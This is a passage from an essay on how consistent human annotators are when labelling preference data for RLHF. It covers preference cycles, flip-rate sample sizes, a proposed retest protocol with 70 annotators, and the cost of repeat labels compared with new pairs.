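A cycle isn't enough to identify its cause either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains how mixing consistent rankings can produce one. An annotator might rank the responses A, B, C for accuracy and B, C, A for brevity. If she thinks about accuracy when comparing A with B and about brevity when comparing C with A, she picks A over B and C over A. She picks B over C on either criterion, so her choices form a cycle without any careless error. Amidei likewise warns that transitivity is a poor test when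 the criterion is as broad as overall quality, which is what most RLHF annotators judge.

Researchers also use cycles to check language model judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that a small Llama 3 model's preferences were intransitive 10.8 percent of the time. A judge that always chose the longer response would produce no cycles, so counting cycles can't replace testing the judge on items with obvious answers.

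### A protocol and its size

Estimating a flip rate of 30 percent to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05²

or about 320 independent repeats. Repeats from the same person are usually correlated, which raises the number by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per person and ρ is their correlation. With eight repeats each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7 and the total is nearly 550. With 20 repeats each, it would be over 900. Recruiting more people is therefore better than asking a few people more questions.

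A suitable study could have 70 annotators and four weekly sessions:

- Each annotator judges eight repeated pairs in every session, mixed in with ordinary work. The pairs come from a pool of 56, so ten people judge each one and researchers can also measure agreement between annotators.
- The responses swap sides on a random half of the repeats.
- Two of the eight pairs appear a second time in each session, so that every pair has one repeat within a session by the end.
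- Each session also includes two obvious-answer items.
- A random half of annotators can declare ties, and a random half can earn the bonus for care.

The study would produce 560 sets of four answers, enough to look for concentrated flips and blocks. The repeats within sessions would provide a baseline for detecting change across sessions and an error rate for the true-and-error model. If 25 percent of answers flipped within a session and 35 percent between two sessions, researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, but they would probably miss smaller ones. With groups of 35 people, they could detect effects of the tie option and bonus only if those effects were large, such as halving the flip rate.

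### Repeats or new pairs

The repeats and obvious items would add 2,800 judgments, or 40 per annotator. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that each human preference label cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. At those prices, the extra judgments would cost $280 to $1,960.

A developer could spend the same money on new pairs instead of repeat labels. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found that when examples are cheap and labels are expensive, labelling many examples once is better than labelling a few repeatedly, as long as the workers are good enough. Chatbot responses are very cheap to produce. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also found that reward models can tolerate many random flips.

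More labels don't always help, though. In the Skywork project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set produced almost no improvement. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that when developers compare finished models using a fixed number of human ratings, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make the comparisons more reproducible than rating more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that the best number of ratings per item depends on the measure. On two datasets, 1,000 ratings in total were enough for several measures if each item had 40 to 100. These ratings came from many people, so the results support collecting more answers per item, but not necessarily from the same person.

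There is a strong case for labeling new pairs instead of repeating every pair, since repeating them all would halve the number of different pairs. That is a weak argument against a small retest, whose 2,800 extra judgments equal less than 2 percent of the training pairs in HH-RLHF. Without those judgments, a developer can't tell whether to correct labels for errors, treat close pairs as ties or give recent labels more weight. Ghafouri and colleagues argue similarly for repeating a small subset, though they say nobody yet knows how small it can be and still be useful.

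Getting people to return may be harder than paying for the labels. In the larger kidney-allocation study, only about a quarter of the people who passed the attention checks completed at least four sessions. At that rate, a developer would need to recruit about 270 people to end up with 70. Companies whose annotators work for them every week would largely avoid this problem.
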